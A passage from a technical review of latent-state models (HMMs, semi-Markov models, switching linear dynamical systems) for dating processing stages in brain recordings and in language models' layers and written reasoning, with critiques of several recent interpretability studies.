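The bracketed term is the probability of the readings at the two early layers and of staying in the early stage between them. The probability of switching to the late stage is 0.2, and $0.8^4$ is the probability of four low readings in that stage. A second input gives the readings HHHHLL. The table lists the joint probability of every possible path for both inputs.

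| Last layer in "early" | HHLLLL | HHHHLL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0147 | 0.0009 |
| 2 | **0.0531** | 0.0033 |
| 3 | 0.0053 | 0.0119 |
| 4 | 0.0005 | **0.0430** |
| 5 | 0.0001 | 0.0043 |
| 6 (never switches) | under 0.0001 | 0.0021 |

The best path switches after layer 2 for the first input and after layer 4 for the second. The same two states therefore fit both inputs, even though their readings differ at layers 3 and 4. Averaging the two inputs' readings at each layer would give 100% high at layers 1 and 2, 50% at layers 3 and 4, and 0% after that, which looks like three stages.

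Listing every path soon becomes impossible. With five states and 32 layers, and no constraint on the order, there are about $2\times10^{22}$ of them. The Viterbi algorithm finds the best one by keeping, for each state at each layer, only the most probable path that ends there:

$$\delta_\ell(j)=\max_i\big[\delta_{\ell-1}(i)\,a_{ij}\big]\,b_j(o_\ell).$$

For HHLLLL, the best path to early at layer 2 has probability 0.648, and the best path to late has probability 0.036. At layer 3, the best path to late switches from early and has probability $0.648\times0.2\times0.8=0.104$. Staying in early gives $0.648\times0.8\times0.1=0.052$. The best path to late is now more probable than the best path to early, and this remains true through the last layer.

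The best path gives a single onset layer but no measure of its certainty. A related procedure, the forward–backward algorithm, adds up the probabilities of all paths instead of keeping only the largest. Dividing each entry in the table by its column total gives a 72% chance that the first input switched after layer 2 and a 66% chance that the second switched after layer 4.

This also helps when readings waver. In HHLHLL, a first-crossing rule would date the event to layer 3, where the first low reading appears, and a last-change rule would date it to layer 5, where the readings become low and stay low. The HMM assigns 56% probability to layer 3, 20% to layer 5, and most of the rest to layer 2.

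### Learning the states from the data

Usually the researcher doesn't know the probabilities and has to estimate them. Expectation-maximisation starts from a guess and repeats two steps. In the first, it uses the current probabilities to calculate how likely each input is to be in each state at each layer. In the second, it uses these results as fractional counts to re-estimate the probabilities. For example, the new probability of staying in the early state is the expected number of times inputs stayed there, divided by the expected number of times they stayed or left.

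We can use the values in the example as the guess and the two inputs as the data. The expected number of stays in early is 0.89 for the first input and 2.81 for the second, and the expected number of exits is 1.97 for both together. The new stay probability is therefore $3.70/5.66=0.65$. The probability of a high reading rises from 0.9 to 0.96 in early and falls from 0.2 to 0.08 in late. With further rounds, these two probabilities approach 1 and 0. Those values fit the two inputs perfectly but would give almost no probability to a third input with a single stray reading, so a realistic fit needs many inputs.

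Each round of fitting makes the readings more probable under the model or leaves their probability unchanged, but the procedure may settle on a local optimum instead of the best solution overall. Researchers therefore run it from several starting points. They also need separate tests to choose the number of states.

### Giving each state a typical length

An ordinary HMM makes an odd assumption about how long a state lasts. If the probability of staying is $a$, the probability of lasting exactly $d$ layers is

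$$P(d)=a^{d-1}(1-a).$$

With $a=0.8$, a stage lasts five layers on average, but its most likely length is one layer (20%), followed by two (16%) and three (12.8%). This distribution poorly describes a stage that usually lasts about eight layers and rarely fewer than five.

The hidden semi-Markov model replaces this rule with an explicit distribution of lengths, $p_j(d)$, for each state $j$. When a state begins, the model draws its length, stays in the state for that many steps, and then moves to another. Yu (2010), in *Hidden semi-Markov models*, traces the idea to speech research in 1980 and counts about three hundred papers on it since. The algorithms are much the same as before, but they must also consider every possible length, which adds little computation for a few dozen layers.

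A narrow distribution of stage lengths can bring back fixed timing. Suppose the early stage lasts three layers with probability 0.9, and one, two, four or five layers with probability 0.025 each. The best path now switches after layer 3 for both HHLLLL and HHHHLL, although neither input's readings change there. If a semi-Markov model finds that all inputs switch at the same layer, the researcher should check whether the readings or the assumed lengths caused this.

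### States that are decoders

Brain researchers have applied these models to recordings whose trials differ in timing. Demanuele, Bähner and colleagues scanned 19 people as they worked through a virtual maze at their own pace (*A statistical approach for segregating cognitive task stages*, 2015). The results from an ordinary HMM, which had no information about what the participants were doing, supported the experimenters' division of the task into stages.

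In an ordinary HMM, a state describes what the recording looks like. Vidaurre, Myers and colleagues (2018), in *Temporally Unconstrained Decoding Reveals Consistent but Time-Varying Stages of Stimulus Processing*, made each state a decoder instead, meaning a set of weights that predicts from the recording what the person has been shown. If $x_{nt}$ is the recording at time $t$ in trial $n$ and $y_{nt}$ describes the stimulus, then

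$$y_{nt}=x_{nt}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\gamma_{ntk}\,w_k+\varepsilon_{nt}.$$

The weights $w_k$ of decoder $k$ are the same in all trials, but the probability $\gamma_{ntk}$ that it is active at time $t$ varies between trials. The last term is noise. When the state changes, the brain carries the information in a different pattern, so the old decoder stops working.

The data came from magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. Ten people each took part in two sessions. Striped patches appeared about every 650 milliseconds, and participants pressed a button when the stripes matched an angle they had memorised. Standard decoding would use a separate decoder for each of about 150 time points. Vidaurre and colleagues tried three to six decoders and show their main results for five.

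The decoders became active in much the same order in nearly all participants and sessions, but at very different times from trial to trial. The transition probabilities did not fix the order, so this is some evidence for a stable sequence. In one example session, the researchers used the correlations between decoder activity and reaction time to construct a typical fast trial and a typical slow one, and the decoders became active about 0.25 seconds earlier in the fast one. Across participants, the decoders' timing predicted reaction times better than chance, even after the researchers removed the effect of how closely the stripes matched the memorised angle. This is the most persuasive result, because the fitting procedure never used the reaction times.

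The accuracy figures are harder to interpret because the method uses the stimulus to decide which decoder is active in a new trial, and then has to predict that same stimulus. Vidaurre and colleagues tried to correct for this by shuffling the stimulus labels between trials and subtracting the accuracy reached on the shuffled data. After this correction, accuracy was still orders of magnitude higher with free timing than with the same number of decoders and fixed timing. But the correction is complete only if the timing is also refitted to the shuffled labels, so that the shuffled data get the same unfair advantage.

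They also simulated what happens when standard decoding ignores variable timing. Each of 200 trials went through five states in order, and the differences in timing built up over the trial. Decoders trained at one moment and tested at others seemed to show an increasingly persistent signal towards the end, because more and more trials were misaligned. Grouping the decoders by similarity also suggested more than five states. Fixed alignment can therefore make processing look more persistent and more fragmented than it is.

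The same design could work for a language model if each state were a probe. Three states would describe all the made-up sentences in which the subject's number appears in code P at a variable layer and changes to code Q four layers later, with one state for the layers before the information appears, one for P and one for Q. Vidaurre and colleagues suggest a "null" state like the first, with all its weights fixed at zero, for times when there is nothing to decode.

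The fitting procedure that Vidaurre and colleagues used would cause problems for language models. It first trains a decoder at each time point on all trials together, groups these decoders into a few clusters, refines them with the timing still fixed, and only then lets the timing vary between trials. At a layer where some sentences are in P and others are already in Q, the first step would produce a probe that mixes the two. They chose this procedure to make their results comparable with standard decoding, but they note that the weights and timing can be estimated together, which would be safer for language models.

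### Finding the start of each stage

In *The Discovery of Processing Stages* (2016), Anderson, Zhang and colleagues looked for brief events that mark the start of a stage in electroencephalography (EEG) data, which records voltages on the scalp. In their model, each significant step in thinking adds a 50-millisecond "bump" to the voltage, with its own pattern across the electrodes. Between bumps, the signal averages zero. The time from one bump to the next varies between trials and follows a semi-Markov model.

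Twenty people memorised 32 pairs of words and then judged whether test pairs came from the list. Some test pairs recombined studied words, and others consisted of new words. Average response times ranged from 702 milliseconds for new words to 1,342 milliseconds for the hardest recombined pairs. Even with measurements reduced to one every 10 milliseconds, a trial of 1.04 seconds allows about 31 million placements of five bumps. The semi-Markov algorithm adds up the probabilities of these placements without listing them.

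Anderson and colleagues settled on five bumps, which divide a trial into six stages. Only the fourth and fifth stages, which they interpret as memory retrieval and decision, clearly differed in length between the types of word pair. When they let these two lengths vary with pair type, the model predicted the data of a left-out participant better in all 20 cases. Letting every stage vary improved on this for only eight participants. This method estimates the length of each stage separately, whereas Sternberg had to infer from total reaction times which stage a delay belonged to.

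Once the onsets are known, researchers can realign other measurements to them. Portoles, Blesa and colleagues (2022), in *Thalamic bursts modulate cortical synchrony locally to switch between states*, found four events in MEG recordings of 18 people doing a similar memory task. When they aligned trials to the start of the retrieval stage, the coordination between brain regions seemed to fade halfway through. When they aligned the trials to the start of the next stage, the coordination lasted until shortly before that stage began. The early fading came from averaging trials with retrieval stages of different lengths.

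### Hidden multivariate patterns

Weindel, van Maanen and Borst (2024), in *Trial-by-trial detection of cognitive events in neural time-series*, turned this into a more general method, the hidden multivariate pattern method. It compares the signal at each moment with a template, such as the 50-millisecond bump, and combines the electrodes with weights learned for each event. The result, $E_i(t)$, measures how strongly the signal at time $t$ resembles event $i$. The method then combines this with the expected interval since the previous event:

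$$\alpha_t(i)=E_i(t)\sum_{d}\alpha_{t-d}(i-1)\;p(d\mid\theta_i).$$

Here $\alpha_t(i)$ is the support for event $i$ at time $t$ from the signal up to that point, and $p(d\mid\theta_i)$ is the probability of an interval $d$. A matching calculation runs backwards from the end of the trial. A weak resemblance can count as an event if it comes at a plausible time after the previous event, while a strong resemblance at the wrong time may not.

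The method can also detect different numbers of events in different conditions. In one dataset, 40 people pressed a button to indicate whether each letter was a target. Weindel and colleagues fitted the data for frequent and rare letters separately and found three events for frequent letters and four for rare ones. The extra event came 365 milliseconds after the letter on average and resembled a signal that earlier research had linked to rare stimuli.

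Weindel, Borst and van Maanen (2025) ran a stronger test in *Decision-making components and times revealed by the single-trial electroencephalogram*. They asked 26 people which of two striped patches had the higher contrast. The difference was always five percentage points, but the overall contrast varied. Higher overall contrast should make the patches quicker to see and the difference harder to judge, so it should shorten early processing and lengthen the decision. They used one model for all contrast levels and found five events. Higher contrast shortened the intervals between the first and third events and lengthened those between the third and fifth, as predicted.

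Total reaction time hides much of this because the two effects partly cancel out. When participants had to answer quickly, a decision model fitted to total reaction times explained 3% of the variation in accuracy between contrast levels. The same model fitted to the decision interval alone explained 66%. When the instructions stressed accuracy, the two versions explained 84% and 83%.

An event marks the start of a process, which may continue after the next event, as in a cascade. The intervals between events therefore don't have to be discrete stages in Sternberg's sense. In the contrast task, the event linked to the hand movement came before the last event linked to the decision, so people seem to have begun to move before they had finished deciding.

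### Events that break the sequence

The hidden multivariate pattern method requires events to come in the same order in every trial. Weindel and colleagues (2024) simulated 1,000 noise-free trials with four events and broke one assumption at a time.

| What the simulation changed | What the method found |
|---|---|
| One event's timing did not depend on the events next to it | It missed that event but found the others |
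| Two events came at the same time on average | It found both but got their times wrong |
| One event became a continuous oscillation | It missed that event but found the others |
| One event occurred in only 40% of trials | It found the event but assigned it a time in every trial |
| One event occurred in only 20% of trials | It missed that event; the others were barely affected |

The 40% case is the most worrying for anyone who wants to date events in single inputs, because the method still assigns a time to the event in the 60% of trials where it never happened. The same could happen with a language model if, for example, it has to recall a fact for only some texts. The researcher could fit these texts separately, as Weindel and colleagues did with rare letters, or let the latent-state model skip a state.

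Variable order is a bigger problem than variable timing. Liu and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B's final answer to a four-fact question can become readable before the first intermediate answer. If the order differs between questions, a model that requires a fixed sequence will place some events at the wrong time or miss them. An HMM that allows transitions between any two states can represent both orders, but it can't represent two processes that run at once unless one state stands for the combination.

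### Few layers and a fixed end

Replacing milliseconds with layers changes several things that these methods rely on, most obviously the number of steps. The average trial in the word-pair task had about 107 measurements, while a 32-layer model gives 32 readings. Five bumps, each five measurements wide, would take up 25 of those 32 readings, so an event in a transformer needs a template only one or two layers wide. Researchers can double the number of readings by also measuring between the attention and the feed-forward network in each layer.

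They can also use far more inputs. Anderson and colleagues had about 18,000 usable trials, whereas a language model can process millions of tokens. More inputs give a more accurate description of the states, but they don't add evidence about when a particular input switched. In the six-layer example, all the probabilities were known exactly, and there was still a 28% chance that HHLLLL switched somewhere other than after layer 2.

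The stack also ends at the same layer for every input. In the event-based brain studies, a trial ends with the response, so a slow stage usually makes the trial longer. In a 32-layer model, the stage lengths always add up to 32, so a longer stage forces another to be shorter, and a negative correlation between their lengths is not evidence that one compensates for the other. The last stage may also be unfinished at the final layer. Yu describes versions of the semi-Markov model that let the final state continue beyond the last observation.

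### When a state only relabels the layer

The most serious obstacle is that each layer has its own weights, so the transformer's hidden states after layer 20 may differ from those after layer 10 in every input, for reasons unrelated to stages. An HMM assumes that a state produces the same kind of reading wherever it occurs. When it is fitted, its states will capture the largest differences they can, which may simply be differences between layers.

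Suppose a reading equals the layer number, from 1 to 32, plus 1 if a certain stage has begun. An ordered model with two states, each described by an average reading, will fit best when it splits the layers near the middle, with averages of roughly 9 and 25. The split will fall at about layer 16 whether the stage began at layer 8 or layer 20. A plot of the states would show two neat stages in every input, but a researcher would learn nothing from them beyond the layer number.

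The obvious remedy of subtracting each layer's average over all inputs can also remove the stage. Suppose a signal jumps from 0 to 1 when the stage begins, and inputs are spread evenly over starting layers 8 to 16. After the subtraction, an input whose stage has begun has a value of 0.89 at layer 8, 0.44 at layer 12 and 0 at layer 16. Every input has a value of 0 before layer 8 and from layer 16 on, so a stage that hasn't begun looks the same as one that began long before.

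It is better to estimate the states and the layer differences together. If $\mu_k$ is the typical reading in state $k$ and $c_\ell$ is an offset shared by all inputs at layer $\ell$, the model becomes

$$o_\ell=\mu_{s_\ell}+c_\ell+\text{variation}.$$

At a layer where some inputs have switched state and others have not, both groups share the same offset, so the difference between them shows the effect of the state. If every input switches at layer 12, the data can't show whether the change belongs in the state's effect $\mu$ or the layer's offset $c$. Stages with variable timing are therefore easier to identify than stages with fixed timing. Identical onsets could mean that the stage begins at the same layer for every input, or that the states are only new labels for the layers.

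### Longer vectors and a changing code

Hidden states also tend to grow longer as the layers add to them, so a state model fitted to the raw vectors may mostly track their length. Anderson and colleagues rescaled each trial as a whole, which makes trials comparable but does not remove any growth within a trial. For a transformer, rescaling every hidden state to the same length makes more sense. Researchers should also leave out the marker at the beginning of the text, whose vector can grow a thousandfold.

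Rescaling makes late changes look smaller. If a layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to a hidden state of length 10, the hidden state turns by 5.7 degrees, but the same addition turns a hidden state of length 50 by only 1.1 degrees. To find out what each layer contributes, a researcher could fit the latent states to the layers' additions instead of the running sum.

A model may also keep the same information but store it in a different direction. Temporally unconstrained decoding counts any such change as a new state, which is useful for studying how information is encoded but not for studying what kind of processing is happening. One remedy is to translate all the layers into a common code before fitting the states, as the tuned lens does for predictions, but this shares the tuned lens's risk of dating events too early. Another is to fit the states to measurements that mean the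 same thing at every layer, such as a probe's confidence that the subject is plural. If the direction changes according to a regular rule, a switching linear dynamical system can include that rule in each state.

### Readings without measurement noise

Brain recordings are noisy, and a latent-state model's emission probabilities allow for that noise. A transformer produces the same hidden states, apart from tiny rounding differences, whenever it processes the same text with the same settings. So the spread of readings within a latent state reflects real differences between texts, such as topic or wording.

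These differences persist from layer to layer because each layer adds to the same running sum. A text about football may have an unusual reading at layer 10 and, for the same reason, at layers 11 and 12. This violates the HMM's assumption that readings are independent once the state is known. In the six-layer example, a low reading is eight times as likely in the late state as in the early state. The HMM multiplies this ratio for each reading, so four low readings in a row favor the late state by 4,096 to 1. If the last three add no new information, the evidence is only 8 to 1, and the HMM's estimate of the onset is far too confident.

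Researchers can reduce this error by making each reading depend on the previous reading as well as on the state. They can also fit the state model to what each layer adds, which helps as long as these additions are less alike from one layer to the next than the readings are. Another option is to vary the timing deliberately by giving the transformer several versions of a text with the same content. Lepori and colleagues did something similar when they added unrelated sentences around a clue. If the state model identifies the right event, its estimated onset should be later in the versions where the added text delays processing.

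Some of these obstacles disappear when the steps are positions in a text. At any given layer, every position passes through the same weights, so there are no layer offsets to mistake for stages. A long written solution also provides hundreds of steps, and its length can vary from problem to problem. Neighbouring positions still share much of their content, so their readings aren't independent either.

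## What latent-state models have found in language models

Two studies have fitted latent-state models to the reasoning that language models write out, using the hidden state at the end of each sentence. Both use a switching linear dynamical system (SLDS), in which each latent state describes how the hidden state changes from one step to the next, rather than its typical value.

### A rule of movement for each state

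Linderman, Blei and colleagues (2016), in *Recurrent Switching Linear Dynamical Systems*, start from the standard version. A latent state $z_t$ changes according to fixed transition probabilities, as in an HMM. An unobserved vector $x_t$ moves by the linear rule belonging to that state, and the measurement $y_t$ is a noisy view of the vector:

$$x_{t+1}=A_{z_{t+1}}x_t+b_{z_{t+1}}+v_t,\qquad y_t=Cx_t+d+w_t.$$

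Each state has its own $A$ and $b$, all the states can share $C$ and $d$, and $v_t$ and $w_t$ are noise.

Suppose $x$ is a single number and there are two states. The first state's rule, $x_{t+1}=0.5x_t+5$, moves $x$ towards 10, and the second state's rule, $x_{t+1}=0.5x_t$, moves it towards 0. Starting from 0, three steps in the first state and two in the second give 5, 7.5, 8.75, 4.38 and 2.19. An ordinary HMM would probably put 5 and 4.38 in the same state because they are close together. The SLDS can separate them because $x$ rose to 5 from 0 and fell to 4.38 from 8.75.

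If the researcher can measure $x$ directly, the second equation is unnecessary and the model becomes an autoregressive HMM. Both studies of written reasoning make this simplification.

In the standard SLDS, the next state depends only on the current one. The recurrent version lets it depend on the vector as well. With two states, the probability that the first state comes next is

$$P(z_{t+1}=1\mid z_t,x_t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_{z_t}x_t+r_{z_t})}}.$$

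If $R=-4$ and $r=32$ in the first state, the chance of staying there is almost 100% when $x$ is 5, 88% when it is 7.5 and 5% when it is 8.75, so the switch happens because $x$ has grown large enough.

Linderman and colleagues tested this on a simulated point that circles an oval track in four states. The recurrent version recovered the states from ten noisy measurements per step and could generate new laps. A standard SLDS generated paths that looked nothing like the track, because how long it stays in a state doesn't depend on the point's position.

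A transformer may well need the recurrent version. If a step begins because an earlier one has written its result into the residual stream, the switch depends on the residual stream's vector. However, both studies of written reasoning use fixed transition probabilities, so they can estimate when a switch happens but not what triggers it.

### Taking recurrent networks apart

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence by applying the same function $F$ to its hidden state at every step. To find out how such a network works, researchers look for fixed points, which are hidden states that $F$ leaves almost unchanged. Near a fixed point $h^*$, and with a constant input, the network is approximately linear:

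$$h_t-h^*\approx J\,(h_{t-1}-h^*),$$

where the matrix $J$, the Jacobian, contains the slopes of $F$ at that point. The network then resembles an SLDS with one linear rule for each fixed point. But the usual method doesn't say which rule applies where, and its errors build up from step to step.

Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, trained a recurrent network together with a second network that chooses a fixed point for each hidden state. In one task, the recurrent network had to remember the last signal, −1 or +1, on each of three channels. They found eight fixed points, the same as the number of possible combinations. Their linear approximation could also follow whole sequences, whereas the older method needed the true hidden state again at every step.

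Here the task predicts the number of states, which makes the result more convincing than a good fit alone. Part of the agreement comes from the training, though, which penalised the network for departing from its linear approximation. The method also can't be applied directly across a transformer's layers, because each layer has its own weights, so there is no single function whose fixed points one could look for.

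### Four states in written reasoning

In *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, Carson and Reisizadeh (2025) recorded the final-layer hidden state at the end of each sentence as eight models, including Gemma 2B and Llama 2 70B, answered questions about maths, general knowledge and common sense. They collected about 9,800 texts with about 40,000 moves from one sentence to the next, or only about four moves per text. They left out moves in which the hidden state changed by less than a minimum amount.

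Carson and Reisizadeh then used principal component analysis (PCA) to reduce the hidden states to the 40 directions of greatest variance, which account for about half of the total variance. The errors from a single linear rule fell into several clusters. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards fit and penalises extra parameters, and a similar criterion suggested four clusters, so they used four latent states. They compared this model with simpler ones on texts not used for fitting, using $R^2$, the share of variance that each model predicts.

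| Model | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Four states, 40 dimensions | 0.74 |
| Four states, all dimensions | 0.60 |
| One state, 40 dimensions | 0.58 |
| One linear rule, all dimensions | 0.51 |
| Four states, each with a constant move | 0.35 |

The fairest comparison is with a one-state model in the same 40 dimensions. Against that model, switching raises $R^2$ by 0.16. But the main text gives a lower $R^2$ for the full model, 0.68, without explaining the discrepancy, and using that figure would reduce the gain to 0.10.

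Carson and Reisizadeh interpret the four states as phases such as breaking a problem down, putting an answer together, exploring and getting stuck, but they don't report checking these names against labelled sentences. The states could also have simpler explanations. The final layer is used to predict the next token, so its hidden state at the end of a sentence may mostly reflect how the next sentence will begin. If the researchers pooled data from all eight models to fit the states, as their description suggests, some clusters may also reflect which model or set of questions a text came from.

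A fitted SLDS transferred well between tasks but poorly between models. One fitted to Llama 2 70B on maths problems had an $R^2$ of 0.73 on the same kind of data and 0.65 on StrategyQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. Its $R^2$ fell to 0.48 on Mistral 7B's maths solutions. The states therefore seem to depend more on the model than on the task, although the paper doesn't explain how it matched the dimensions of different models.

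Their second experiment has a clearer event to detect. They gave Llama 2 70B and Gemma 7B neutral questions on twelve themes of misinformation and, in some runs, inserted misleading prompts at chosen steps. After each of about 50 sentences, they asked the model whether the false claim was true and computed a belief score, the probability of "true" divided by the combined probability of "true" and "false". In most runs, the score either stayed near 0 or jumped to near 1, sometimes after the model had resisted at first. An SLDS with three states, for rejecting the claim, wavering and accepting it, predicted the final belief correctly in 88% of Llama's runs and 85% of Gemma's.

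This is the better evidence for a stage with variable timing, because the belief score is an independent sign that something changed and the jump can come at different sentences in different runs. The size of the SLDS's advantage over simpler models is less certain, because the paper's text and table give different results for those models. For predicting the next hidden state, a single linear rule has an $R^2$ of about 0.45 in the text but 0.35 and 0.33 in the table, compared with 0.72 and 0.69 for the SLDS. The misleading prompts also changed the text the model was reading, so the states may partly track the prompts' topic or wording.

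### Before and after reasoning training

*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (Harrasse, Lan and colleagues, 2026) compared four base models with versions trained to reason step by step. The reasoning versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 14B and Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B were trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Qwen2.5 32B was paired with QwQ-32B. The models worked on problems from three maths collections and MMLU-Pro, a broad exam.

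They took the hidden state at each sentence's last token, one layer at a time. They reduced these states to fewer dimensions with CEBRA, a method from brain research that trains a neural network, in this case to place neighbouring sentences from the same solution close together and to place distant sentences and sentences from other problems far apart. They then fitted an SLDS and chose the number of states by BIC.

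The reasoning versions used more states on average, though in Llama the difference was tiny (4.65 against 4.60). They also stayed longer in a state in three of the four pairs. The most consistent change was in transition structure, which rose in every pair. Harrasse and colleagues use this term for how far the probabilities of the next state are from being equal, averaged over states.

This measure adds very little to the other two. If a model with $K$ states stays in its current state with probability $p$, and moves to each other state with probability at most $1/K$, the distance from equal probabilities equals $p-1/K$. The last two columns of the table compare this formula with the reported values.

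| Model | States in use | Chance of staying | $p-1/K$ | Reported transition structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, base | 4.60 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Llama 8B, reasoning | 4.65 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Qwen 1.5B, base | 2.60 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 5.30 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Qwen 14B, base | 3.00 | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Qwen 14B, reasoning | 5.80 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
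| Qwen 32B, base | 5.25 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| QwQ-32B | 5.59 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.60 |

The formula comes within 0.02 of every reported value. The rise in transition structure therefore mostly reflects that the reasoning models use more states or stay in them longer. It isn't evidence that the states come in a set order, because the formula doesn't depend on which state follows which.

Harrasse and colleagues ran several controls on persistence. On school maths problems that both the reasoning and base versions of Qwen 14B solved, a state lasted 8.65 sentences on average in the reasoning version and 2.86 in the base version, so accuracy alone doesn't explain the difference. They also retrained CEBRA on random pairs of non-neighbouring sentences from the same solution, in case pairing neighbours had created the persistence. States still lasted longer in the reasoning versions than in the base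 versions in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. But both kinds of training reward CEBRA for keeping sentences from the same solution together, so a state could persist because it reflects the problem's topic, which doesn't change between sentences.

Another of their experiments complicates the paper's title. As they trained Llama 3.1 8B on 100,000 reasoning texts, its chance of staying in a state fell. They suggest that persistence may recover only with longer training or if all the weights are trained.

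### What the states correspond to

To interpret the states, Harrasse and colleagues had another language model label each sentence of the school maths solutions with a kind of reasoning, such as planning or checking. In Qwen 1.5B, one state contained 78% of the sentences expressing uncertainty and 68% of those checking earlier work. Qwen 1.5B used nearly five states on this dataset, so this concentration is unlikely to be due to chance. Sentences stating the final answer also tended to share a state, but those planning or setting up the problem were spread across more states.

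This is better evidence for distinct kinds of work than the unchecked names in the earlier study. But the labels describe the text, and the hidden state at the end of a sentence contains information about that sentence's words. The latent state could therefore reflect phrases such as "let me check" rather than a change in how the model computes.

The choice of layer matters here. Harrasse and colleagues recommend middle layers because the next-token prediction dominates the hidden state in late ones. Yet their main table by dataset uses the final layers they studied, such as layer 31 in Llama. The same concern applies to Carson and Reisizadeh, who used only the last layer.

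### Changing the states

Harrasse and colleagues tested whether the states matter by applying each state's linear rule to the wrong sentences. Predictions became much worse, especially in later layers. The test changes the SLDS but not the language model, so it can show that the fitted rules differ but not that the language model uses anything corresponding to them.

In their other experiment, they changed the base model's hidden state every 20 tokens. They took the hidden state at a late layer, found the nearest latent state of the reasoning version, and looked up which state was most likely to follow. They then pushed the hidden state in the direction given by that next state's rule. They tested this on problems that the base model had failed in all eight attempts. With the pushes, Qwen 1.5B solved 60% of 50 hard school maths problems at least once in eight new attempts, and Llama 8B solved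 46% of 30.

These gains are hard to attribute to the states. If a model solves a problem in 10% of attempts, it has a 43% chance of failing eight times in a row, and then a 57% chance of succeeding at least once in the next eight. So the model would have solved some of the problems in a second round of attempts without pushes. Harrasse and colleagues don't report a second run without pushes or a run with pushes of the same size in random directions.

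The pushes also may not move the model from one stage to the next. The chance of staying in a state is around 0.8, so the most likely next state is usually the current one, and most pushes would strengthen the rule that already applies. Even if the gain is real, it might come from making the base model more persistent.

The states seem to carry some information about whether a solution will succeed. Harrasse and colleagues started four solutions, scored each after a quarter of the token budget, and continued the best one. The score included how much time a solution had spent in states associated with failure. With further restarts, the method beat a standard vote over several solutions in 11 of 12 settings, and its average gain across all 12 was 4.5 percentage points. But the score also included other measures, so the comparison doesn't show how much the states contributed.

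### A better fit without stages

Adding states can improve the fit even when a system doesn't switch between states, but both studies take the better fit as evidence that the language model does. For example, when straight lines are fitted to the curve $y=x^2$ for values of $x$ spread evenly from −1 to 1, one line explains none of the variance, two explain 94%, and four explain 99.6%. The gain is large at first and then tapers off. Harrasse and colleagues see a similar pattern in their fits and take it as support for a small number of discrete states.

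In a more realistic case, Linderman and colleagues fitted a recurrent SLDS to the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, and the model approximated the motion well. The Lorenz system follows the same smooth equations throughout, so the discrete states were only a convenient way to approximate a curve. Smith and colleagues note that adding states makes an SLDS more flexible but can make it harder to interpret.

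Harrasse and colleagues also found a small gain in fit. In the comparisons they list for two maths collections, switching raised $R^2$ by 0.035 to 0.116 over a single linear rule. The gain was larger for the base model than for the reasoning version in all six pairs, averaging 0.080 and 0.048 respectively. If the gain measured how clearly a model switches between stages, reasoning training would have made the stages less distinct.

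Part of the gain may come from hindsight. Harrasse and colleagues infer the states from the whole solution, including the hidden states they then predict, and they describe no held-out test for the gain. Suppose the moves between sentences are random numbers from a single bell curve with a variance of 1. If we label each move "up" or "down" after seeing it and predict the average of its group (0.80 or −0.80), the labels explain 64% of the variance even though there are no states. Swapping the labels would make the predictions far worse, as in the experiment with the wrong rules. With ten equally noisy dimensions, splitting the moves along one of them would still explain about 6% of the variance. An actual fit is less crude, but a gain of a few hundredths is small enough for hindsight to matter.

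Carson and Reisizadeh used held-out texts, which protects against fitting noise with extra parameters but not against using later parts of a text to infer an earlier state. In the body of the paper, they say they infer the state from the hidden states up to that point, but the formula in their appendix uses the whole text.

Harrasse and colleagues also shuffled the sentences of each solution before fitting the states. The gain became negative in every case, between −0.047 and −0.437, so sentence order matters, and hindsight is less likely to explain the whole gain. However, shuffling destroys smooth changes as well as abrupt ones. The size of the drop is also puzzling, because a model with several states can always match the single-rule baseline by using the same rule in every state. Fitting the states to simulated solutions that follow one linear rule would be a more direct comparison.

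The number of states is also uncertain. Harrasse and colleagues prove that a model with too many states can fit exactly as well as the true one while making states seem to last for less time. Suppose a state accounts for half of all sentences and continues with probability 0.8. If we split it into two identical states and choose between them at random at each step, the overall chance of staying in the same state falls by 0.2, but the fit doesn't change. BIC would penalise an exact copy for its extra parameters, but two slightly different states may improve the fit to real data enough to outweigh the penalty.

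### Sentences as units of time

Using one reading per sentence places every boundary between sentences, even if the work changed partway through one. It also makes persistence, the chance of staying in the same stage at each step, depend on sentence length. If a stage lasts three long sentences, its persistence is about 0.67. If another model writes the same content in six short sentences, persistence rises to 0.83. That increase is slightly larger than the difference between the base and reasoning versions of Llama 8B (0.70 and 0.82), so persistence should also be compared per token.

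Neither study defines its states by sentence number, so a state can begin early in one solution and late in another. But each study reads all its sentences at the same layer, so differences in timing across layers could produce false states. Suppose the language model checks a result in every sentence, finishing by layer 18 in easy sentences and by layer 26 in hard ones. At layer 22, the check is complete in the easy sentences but still in progress in the hard ones. A latent-state model could then assign the two groups to different states, even though the language model does the same work in both.

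### Using layers as time

Sarfati, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*, treated depth as time but did not use discrete states. They cut Thoreau's *Walden* into thousands of 50-token passages and followed the last token's hidden state through the 24 layers of GPT-2 medium. These hidden states followed similar paths even though the passages had different meanings. Keeping 256 of the 1,024 dimensions after each layer was enough to recover most of the model's final prediction, although the 256 directions gradually changed with depth.

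They approximated the path from layer $t$ to a later layer $t+\tau$ by

$$x(t+\tau)=R(t+\tau)\,\Lambda(t,\tau)\,R(t)^{\top}x(t)+w(t,\tau).$$

The matrices $R$ describe the main directions at each layer, $\Lambda$ stretches or shrinks the vector along them, and $w$ is a random remainder. The model includes $w$ even though GPT-2's computation isn't random, because the last token's hidden state at layer $t$ doesn't contain everything that later layers use, such as the hidden states of the earlier tokens.

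This model applies the same matrices at a given layer to every passage, so it assumes that stages occur at the same layers in each one. If a stage begins three layers late in one passage, the delay can only appear in the remainder. Hidden states from different layers also formed distinct clusters, so an HMM fitted to the raw vectors could easily learn states that just correspond to layers.

An SLDS could build on this by adding a state-dependent movement to the average movement at each layer:

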